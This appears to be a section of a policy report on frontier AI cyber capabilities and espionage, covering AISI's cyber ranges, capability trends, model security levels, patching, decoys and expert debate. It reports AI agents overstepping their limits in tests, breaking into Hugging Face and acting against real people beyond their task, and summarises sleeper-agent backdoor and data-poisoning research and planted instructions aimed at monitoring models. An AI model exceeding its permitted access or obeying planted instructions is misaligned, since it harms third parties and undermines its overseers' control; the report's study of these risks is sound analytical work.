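### Flags and ranges

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system that has a flaw, and the model succeeds if it finds the text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

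Each challenge tests a skill or two in isolation, whereas a real break-in takes many steps in the right order. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must get through. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from looking around to taking complete control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside.

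In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A long chain of steps makes progress look sudden. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish all 32 steps in only about 1 attempt in 29. At 96.3% it would finish 3 in 10, and at 98.4% it would finish 6 in 10. This is a simplification, since real models can retry a failed step, but the lesson for governments is still that a model that never finishes a range may be only slightly worse than one that often does.

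| Range | Model | Reported | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
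| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, small differences in the table could be luck. AISI's first figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the range, so its failure revealed little about whether it could have attacked the machinery.

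By the summer the best models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, were nearly completing The Last Ones (The Decoder, *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*), so AISI needed a harder test.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, and the model has to take administrative control of the research domain. AISI had planted a route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that Zero Energy had no planted route.

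AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, took control of the research domain every time in 12 attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra did the same in each of the 11 attempts it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, attacking 30 such networks, about as many as the GTG-1002 hackers attacked, would cost roughly $5,000 in model use, though a real attacker would also have to pay for everything the test left out.

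The model succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, so its success rate there is very likely at least 75%. The runs are much weaker evidence of how it would do on other networks.

A mistake in the set-up also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, with more access to internal systems but no login credentials, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI plans to test the next version from two positions, one outside the network and one inside.

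AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More computing, better software around the model or a person steering it could improve the results. That is a fair claim about the models' ability on this network, but a real network with people watching it might well resist them better than Zero Energy did.

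### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks, then calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a time horizon of 16 minutes.

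In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold at the slower rate and nearly 6-fold at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. If task length doubled every 4.7 months, it would take a little over two years to go from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the set. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were no longer hard enough to find out.

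The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 29 times that many.

Other groups get similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from software-engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit. All three rates rely on estimates of how long people take, so they could share an error, but it would have to be large for the true doubling time to be years rather than months.

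### The "Critical" label

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. It was the first model to get that label. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

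OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the first way. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on that set than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and the post doesn't make clear how much guidance the experts gave.

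In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security company Irregular concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the behavior it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to contradict OpenAI's label, but the two companies may only be using "hardened" differently, since the word has no agreed threshold. After Zero Energy, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

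OpenAI had a reason to want the "Critical" label, which makes a product look powerful. But the label also obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did so. AISI, which has no product to sell, has since had a similar result, and that matters more than OpenAI's motives in judging the rating.

The label matters to intelligence services partly because it limits who can use the model. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI switched the safeguards off, and a state that stole the weights could presumably remove them too.

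A state could also wait for a model whose weights anyone can download. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cites a lag of four to six months between private and open models and expects open models with abilities like Astra's in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). On the range The Last Ones, the lag was about seven months, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. If either figure is about right, keeping a model private gives other states' defenders less than a year of extra time.

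### What a simulated network leaves out

Nobody defended the networks in any of these tests. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to what it detected. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Haigh warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

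Irregular's scores suggest that evading detection is a serious gap. Astra succeeded in every exercise on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85%. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. As a rough illustration, a model with a 52% chance of getting past each of five independent checks would get through unnoticed about 4% of the time.

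How much detection matters depends on what the intruder wants. A thief who has copied a model's weights can succeed even if the owner finds out afterwards. But a spy who wants to know how good a rival's drones are needs the rival to keep using them in the same way, and a rival that finds the intruder may change its plans or plant false reports. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run would have given an alert security team more than 15 hours to notice something.

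A classified military network differs from the ranges in other ways, some of which make Zero Energy more realistic. AISI lists the range's lack of connection to cloud services, which most companies now use, as a limitation, but armed forces keep much of their most secret material on separate networks that also lack this connection. Zero Energy's software also lacked the newest security updates, which happens in armies too.

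The larger difference is the starting point, because many classified networks have no connection to the internet and an AI model in a distant data centre can't reach them. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, disclosed that an infected flash drive had carried spying software into classified American military networks in 2008. Disconnected networks can therefore be breached, but a person had to bring the software in. Software brought in this way also can't consult a frontier model as it works, whereas both Astra models were in effect doing so for many hours at a time. When a secret is on a well-separated network, AI may help a state that already has a human agent inside much more than a state without one.

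But most military AI work is not entirely behind such a wall. The start-ups and defence suppliers that CSET found in Chinese contracts probably have ordinary company networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh said that AISI's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. A foreign intelligence service might learn more from the firm that makes an army's targeting software than from the army.

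### Getting in and finding out

The models in these tests could check whether they had succeeded. A flag is a particular piece of text, and the target in Zero Energy was a credential that either gives control of the research computers or doesn't. An intruder can rarely check secrets about military strength this way.

If a navy's engineers have reported that seven out of ten attack drones reached their targets, a spy who controls the navy's network still has to find that report among perhaps millions of files. There may be several versions, and a summary written for a minister may be more optimistic than the engineers' own. The spy also has to know whether the test was realistic, for example whether anyone was jamming the drones, and whether counter-espionage officers planted the file. Then somebody has to work out what that success rate would mean against the spy's own navy.

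Language models can probably help with the searching and sorting, but none of AISI's ranges measures how well they do it. The model that the GTG-1002 hackers used invented passwords, which gives some reason to doubt that models do it well.

Some of what a government wants to know isn't on any network. Commanders may talk about a system's failures without writing them down, and no file can show how an untested weapon will perform in battle. The tests are therefore better evidence that AI will help states copy each other's technology than that it will help them judge each other's strength.

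### Agents that left the test

Several times in 2026, AI agents under test acted against real targets. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own evaluations, which covered seven models and 122 runs, had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and they misused it in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access.

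The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that skills from simulated networks carry over to real ones, because nobody had set up that target as a test for the agents. It is weaker evidence about military networks, since Hugging Face exists to share models and data with the public. OpenAI later recreated the conditions with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safeguards, tried to access them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Those tests measured whether a model will stray from its task, not whether it could break in if a spy told it to.

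### The warning about encryption

Spies can also learn secrets by reading messages they have already intercepted. On 2 December 2026, the day after AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NSA warned that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened some current encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses. The NSA urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that it also advised them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once.

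In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA added that the threat was not immediate or widespread. Experts told the Associated Press that current encryption was not broken, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed and called the discovery "a big deal". Neither the government nor the companies have published the discovery, so outsiders can't judge which description is more accurate. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical weakness that its models had helped find in codes meant to resist quantum computers, but a US official said the government's warning concerned something else.

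The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The atomic spy cases provide a precedent. American codebreakers worked for years on Soviet messages from the Second World War, and the results led them to Klaus Fuchs in 1949, after he had copied the secrets and at about the time the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

Old messages about military AI may lose their value even faster. If a rival decrypts a 2026 report on a drone's performance in 2031, the drone will probably be running different software by then. Other secrets last longer, such as the names of agents, the sounds a navy could use to recognise a submarine, or a government's private view of when it would fight. Early access to a weakness in encryption matters most, because a state that can decrypt current messages could follow a rival's tests almost as they happen, without entering its network.

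The warning also had a drawback for the NSA, which breaks codes as well as making them. Foreign governments can read the advice too, and if they upgrade, the agency loses whatever the weakness would have let it read. The NSA apparently decided that protecting American secrets mattered more, and it limited the loss by withholding the details. That will help only until somebody else makes the same discovery, as happened to GCHQ with public-key cryptography. A foreign laboratory that did so would have no reason to tell Washington.

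## Tests and use of AI in counter-espionage

An AI model that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owner close that route. AI might also help guards notice a spy on the staff, recognise customers who are copying a model, cut the number of people who need to know a secret, and plant false information for thieves to find. The evidence for these uses includes thousands of results on software flaws but very few on catching spies.

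### Repairing flaws before someone uses them

The best controlled test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, concluded in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' AI systems searched open-source programs for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 and repaired 43. Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

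The totals combine the work of seven systems, so a single system may do much worse. The conditions also helped. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition, explains that the organisers supplied each scored program with at least one harness, a piece of code that feeds inputs into the program and gives the search a starting point. An army's own software would need harnesses before these systems could search it in the same way. All the programs were in C or Java. According to CyberScoop, the teams repaired 11 of the 12 real flaws in the Java programs and none of the six in the C programs. Six is a small sample, but the failures in C matter because the language is common in operating systems and in the software inside machines, including weapons.

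A much larger effort began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and judged that 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious. OpenAI has its own programme for defenders, called Daybreak.

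Repairs were far slower. By late May, software maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, they had repaired 97 of 1,596, according to the company's dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. If that average covers only finished repairs, the real delay was probably much longer, since most of the 530 were still open. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time.

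Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has a good reason for some of this secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but the secrecy also makes the company's claims hard to check.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an outside check from September, counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's ledger. They don't show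 that the other findings were false, since nobody had yet reported most of them to a maintainer.

The backlog of more than 23,000 findings not yet in the ledger is itself a secret. Many of the findings may be minor or mistaken, but any intelligence service would want a list of possible vulnerabilities in the world's software.

Companies that repair their own code patch flaws faster than volunteers do. Anthropic's customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A defence supplier that controls its own software is in a similar position, though it probably also relies on open-source components that others have to fix.

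### Watching networks and staff

A company can record who opens which file, but it has too few people to read the records. AI could read all of them, though there is little published evidence that this catches spies. Anthropic mentions that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account. That is one success, reported without a count of failures or false alarms.

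Researchers mostly test insider detection on artificial data, because real cases are rare and companies keep them private. In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), Tuor and colleagues trained neural networks on the computer records of 4,000 simulated employees, among whom experts had hidden a few insiders. On average, the best network ranked the insiders' activity as more unusual than about 95.5% of all the activity it saw. But in a workforce of 4,000, about 180 people would score at least that high on any given day, and nearly all of them would be innocent.

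A newer language model could read those 180 alerts and dismiss most of them. If, for illustration, it dismissed 95%, investigators would still have nine cases a day in a company that might have no spy, and if there were a spy, the model might dismiss the alert that pointed to them.

An incident at Anthropic shows how much a company can miss even when every request passes through its own service. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The company then contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights or customer data, so the harm was small, but professional spies might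 have done more.

Monitoring works best against people who behave oddly. Linwei Ding uploaded files from Google for a year, which should in principle have stood out. Klaus Fuchs would have been much harder to catch, since reading secret work on the implosion bomb was his job.

### Recognising a copier

A company that sells access to a model can look for customers who are training a rival model on its answers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists one simple measure, limiting how many questions an account may ask. This would have done little against the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described, which averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, as many as a busy programmer might have in a few weeks.

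The developer therefore has to find patterns across accounts, such as thousands of customers who ask similar questions in the same form. Anthropic announced that it had built software to do this and had caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. It said MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Catching one large campaign doesn't reveal how many smaller ones went unnoticed. An honest company that tests its product with thousands of automated questions may also look like it is copying the model, so a developer with strict detection loses customers. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 agreed that it was very uncertain how well defences specific to AI would work.

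### Five levels of security, and where the developers stand

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker a system at each level could probably stop. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it and adds more.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
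|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, dishonest employees | Insider-threat programme, decoy systems, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving, integrity tests of staff, four layers |
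| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The same states can be the attackers at SL4 and SL5, but they put more effort into an SL5 attack. A leading service can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A model that a rival government expected to decide a war would presumably justify a top-priority operation, and SL4 would not be enough to protect it. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for that level, appeared in May 2026.

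On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3 (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic had admitted in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the more advanced state hackers.

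Neither company disputed the rating in the replies summarised by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that countering states would take more investment and co-operation with the government, while OpenAI said that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. It matters whether the companies are at SL3 or just below it, because SL3 is the lowest level that should stop a dishonest employee. Contractors gained access to Mythos Preview, which is a reason to suspect that the companies are below SL3.

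The levels measure how well a company protects its weights and leave out much of what a spy might want. Weights are easier to guard because they are so large. If the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave a building, copying two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, while copying a one-megabyte report on how the model performed in a military exercise would take one second. Strict limits on outgoing data could therefore stop a rival from copying a model but not from learning how good it is.

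Know-how is also hard to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the methods behind a model and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights.

### Fewer people with access

Anyone with access to a secret could leak it. If each person had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), a secret shared by 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of leaking that year. With 30 people, the chance would be 3%.

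Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer limits access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting engineers use the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. AI may also help, because a developer whose AI agents do more of the programming needs fewer programmers who know how everything works.

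A small team is still secure only if its members can be trusted. Fuchs was so central to his laboratory's work that he would have kept his access after almost any cut in staff. An AI agent that replaces an engineer needs access to the engineer's files, so it must be guarded too.

### Decoys, false data and the fog of war

Counter-espionage services can also let a spy in and give him false information. In the early 1980s the CIA fed flawed designs to Soviet buyers of Western technology, according to Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the operation. He wrote in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. His account has little independent confirmation, but the method is old.

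Decoys have done well in at least one large experiment on networks. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues (2021) had more than 130 professional security testers attack networks, some of which contained decoy machines, and told some of the testers that deception might be in use. The testers' behaviour changed most when they had been warned and decoys were present. A state might therefore gain by letting rivals know that some of its files are false.

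AI makes it easy to produce convincing fake files. A navy could hide its one real report on a drone trial among 50 invented ones, each with plausible tables and complaints from engineers. Its own staff would then need a reliable way to tell which one was real, and a spy who learned that method could also find the real report.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, applies the argument to nuclear forces in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). Many strategists fear that AI will search satellite, radar and sonar data well enough to find all of an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines, which would make a disarming first strike possible. Geist argues that the hiding side can use AI as well. The enemy has to infer from sensor signals that a missile is there, and a state that understands how the enemy does this can supply misleading signals. AI could help that state design decoys and decide when to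 move them. On this view, AI may increase commanders' uncertainty instead of reducing it.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued the opposite in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argue that hiding is getting harder because states now watch more continuously and with more kinds of sensor. A dummy launcher that looks right in a photograph may have the wrong heat or radar signature, and a convoy of dummies may send no radio messages. A decoy costs more when it has to fake more signals at once.

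Decoys can protect launchers even from an attacker with fairly accurate sensing. Suppose an attacker has to pick out 20 real launchers from among decoys. If it identifies each one correctly 90% of the time, it has a 12% chance of finding all 20. At 99% the chance is 82%, so a modest improvement in sensing could undo the protection. But the attacker would also have to know that its accuracy was 99%, and it can't check this against launchers that the enemy is hiding. The enemy may even have chosen which objects the attacker's AI learned to recognise as launchers. This strongly supports Geist's argument, and it fits Fearon's doubt that any AI could reliably estimate a first strike's chance of success.

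The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that decoys still work. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The claim comes from the side that built the decoys, and Russia had a weaker reconnaissance system than the United States has.

Geist's reassuring conclusion depends on what a state hides. Hiding where a navy's submarines are, but not how many it has, discourages a first strike without misleading rivals about who is stronger. Decoys that hide the strength of a military AI system can mislead them about who is stronger, and in the bargaining example, a less accurate spy made a cautious rival more likely to start a war by mistake. A rival warned about the decoys might ignore its spy altogether. A cautious rival would then be safe again, but a bolder one would go back to gambling as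 if it had no spy.

### Does the defender win in the end?

Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage after a dangerous transition period, because a program has a limited number of flaws, its developer can search all the code before release, and a repaired flaw normally stays repaired. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model.

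That result also raises doubt about whether the supply of flaws is running out. The older model had presumably missed most of those flaws, and a future model may find more that Mythos Preview missed. If the supply is running out, each stronger model should at some point find fewer flaws in the same code.

Defenders may also have less of a head start than they think. The security firm AISLE reported that small, openly available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, according to Fortune (2026). AISLE gave those models the relevant piece of code, which made the task much easier than searching millions of lines. Still, an attacker with a rough idea of where to look might be able to find such flaws with a free model.

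Finding a flaw helps the defender only if somebody installs the patch. A US health research official said that hospitals and other health organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, against 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If open models follow private ones within the four to six months that Haigh cites, most sectors could patch the flaws that today's best model finds before an open model can find them too, but hospitals could not. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its published patch by comparing the old code with the new.

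Armed forces, like hospitals, may be slow to fix software flaws. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* mentions known weaknesses in older weapon systems, logistics and infrastructure networks. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that testers had found critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. In one case the developers had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. A military can't update a missile's software overnight, because it has to test that the missile still works.

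Fast repair could also make a crisis more dangerous. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of secret software flaws and the code to exploit them, and estimated that the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A state with hidden access to a rival's air-defence network can wait to use it if it expects to keep that access for years. If the rival's AI might fix the flaw that provides it next month, the state has more reason to use the access now.

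Patching software doesn't stop human agents. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants as ways to steal model weights, and warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. If AI makes software harder to break into, intelligence services will probably recruit more people. Anthropic (2026) argues from cases of misuse that, even online, attackers gain more from using AI to work faster and more broadly at every step of an intrusion than from using it to find new flaws.

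Strict security also slows a developer's own work. Rosen says that better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting what employees can see. RAND expects real losses of productivity from SL4 upwards, and at SL5 a company would have to leave a fault unrepaired if fixing it meant connecting an outside device to the isolated network. In a close race, a developer that is alone in accepting these losses may fall behind its rivals, but one that refuses them may have its work stolen. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require the laboratories to do more.

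AI used for counter-espionage is itself a target. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists sabotage and manipulation of the company's models alongside theft, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulation, would treat malicious changes to a model's weights as a critical incident. An intruder might not need to change the weights, because a model that reads files for signs of spying also reads whatever the spy has written in them, which could include instructions to ignore the evidence. Guard models can also cause security problems without an enemy's involvement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

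A rival could also tamper with a model before its owner starts using it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger in models of very different sizes, though the trigger only made them produce gibberish. Planting a useful trigger in a military's monitoring system would be much harder. But developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where a foreign intelligence service can easily publish.

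## Expert arguments, interviews and war games

Tests on simulated networks can measure what AI does to a computer system, but not how a government would behave after learning that a rival's military AI was far ahead of its own. Specialists therefore argue about this from theory and past crises, and a few have run war games.

The collection by Kreps and colleagues contains four of the clearest arguments. Its contributors write mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their points about secrecy and fear apply to military AI more widely.

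### Fog or speed

Sarah Kreps argues that ignorance before AGI is the greater danger, basing her case on the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. A state that arms for its own safety can frighten its neighbours into arming too, especially if they can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. She compares the period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and clashed over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so states could be guessing about each other for a long time, and she would rather shorten that period.

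She also expects AGI to help. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do at home and abroad. If rival states ran separate systems but agreed on how to test their assumptions, their forecasts might converge. She thinks shared forecasts could do more for peace than shared intentions.

Her comparison simplifies the history, because the Cuban crisis came after satellites had exposed the Soviet missile bluff, when the two sides roughly agreed on who was stronger. A shared forecast would also calm both sides only if it showed that neither would gain from a war. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that the forecasts would be much good. He thinks AI could not predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because too many small interactions would affect the answer. Even if AI gave probabilities, it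 would be hard to tell good ones from bad, because there are so few comparable wars to check them against.

Kreps's argument depends more on visibility than on speed, and she admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may be worse off. If both raced in secret, they would be just as uncertain about each other and have less time to resolve that uncertainty.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the danger is the pace of AI development. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks companies are already cutting corners. Outside testers sometimes had months with a model before its release, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. By his reading in 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax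 its safeguards if competitors did so.

He fears two kinds of war in particular. In a "flash war", automated systems on each side would react to each other before anyone understood what was happening, much as in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In a preemptive war, a state would strike because it believed, even on incomplete information, that its rival was about to gain an unstoppable advantage. The Cold War superpowers had years to work out hotlines and doctrines, while rivals' relative positions in AI can change within weeks.

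Intelligence also goes out of date faster when AI progress is rapid. Suppose a report on a rival's AI is six months old when a minister reads it. If the rival's abilities double every year by some measure, the report understates them by a factor of 1.4. If they double every four months, it understates them by a factor of 2.8. While a fast race lasts, it therefore worsens the kind of ignorance that Kreps worries about.

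A faster transition may be more dangerous each year, but it is also shorter, and the two essays disagree about how to weigh the two. If, to use invented numbers, a slow transition takes 20 years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. A five-year transition would be safer only if its yearly risk stayed below about 4%. At 5% a year, the total would be about 23%. Nobody knows the real figures, and neither essay tries to estimate them.

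The two agree more on what to do. Brundage also wants states to know more about what the others are doing, and suggests that they account for how they use their computing power until little "dark compute" remains. He concedes that signals visible from outside probably won't distinguish civilian from military use. Most surprisingly, he thinks Washington and Beijing might work together on securing frontier models, since neither wants a terrorist group or a reckless small state to steal one. They would let researchers everywhere try to break the security designs and publish the results. That would make theft less likely, but if the designs worked, each country would also know less about the other.

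### What leaders believe

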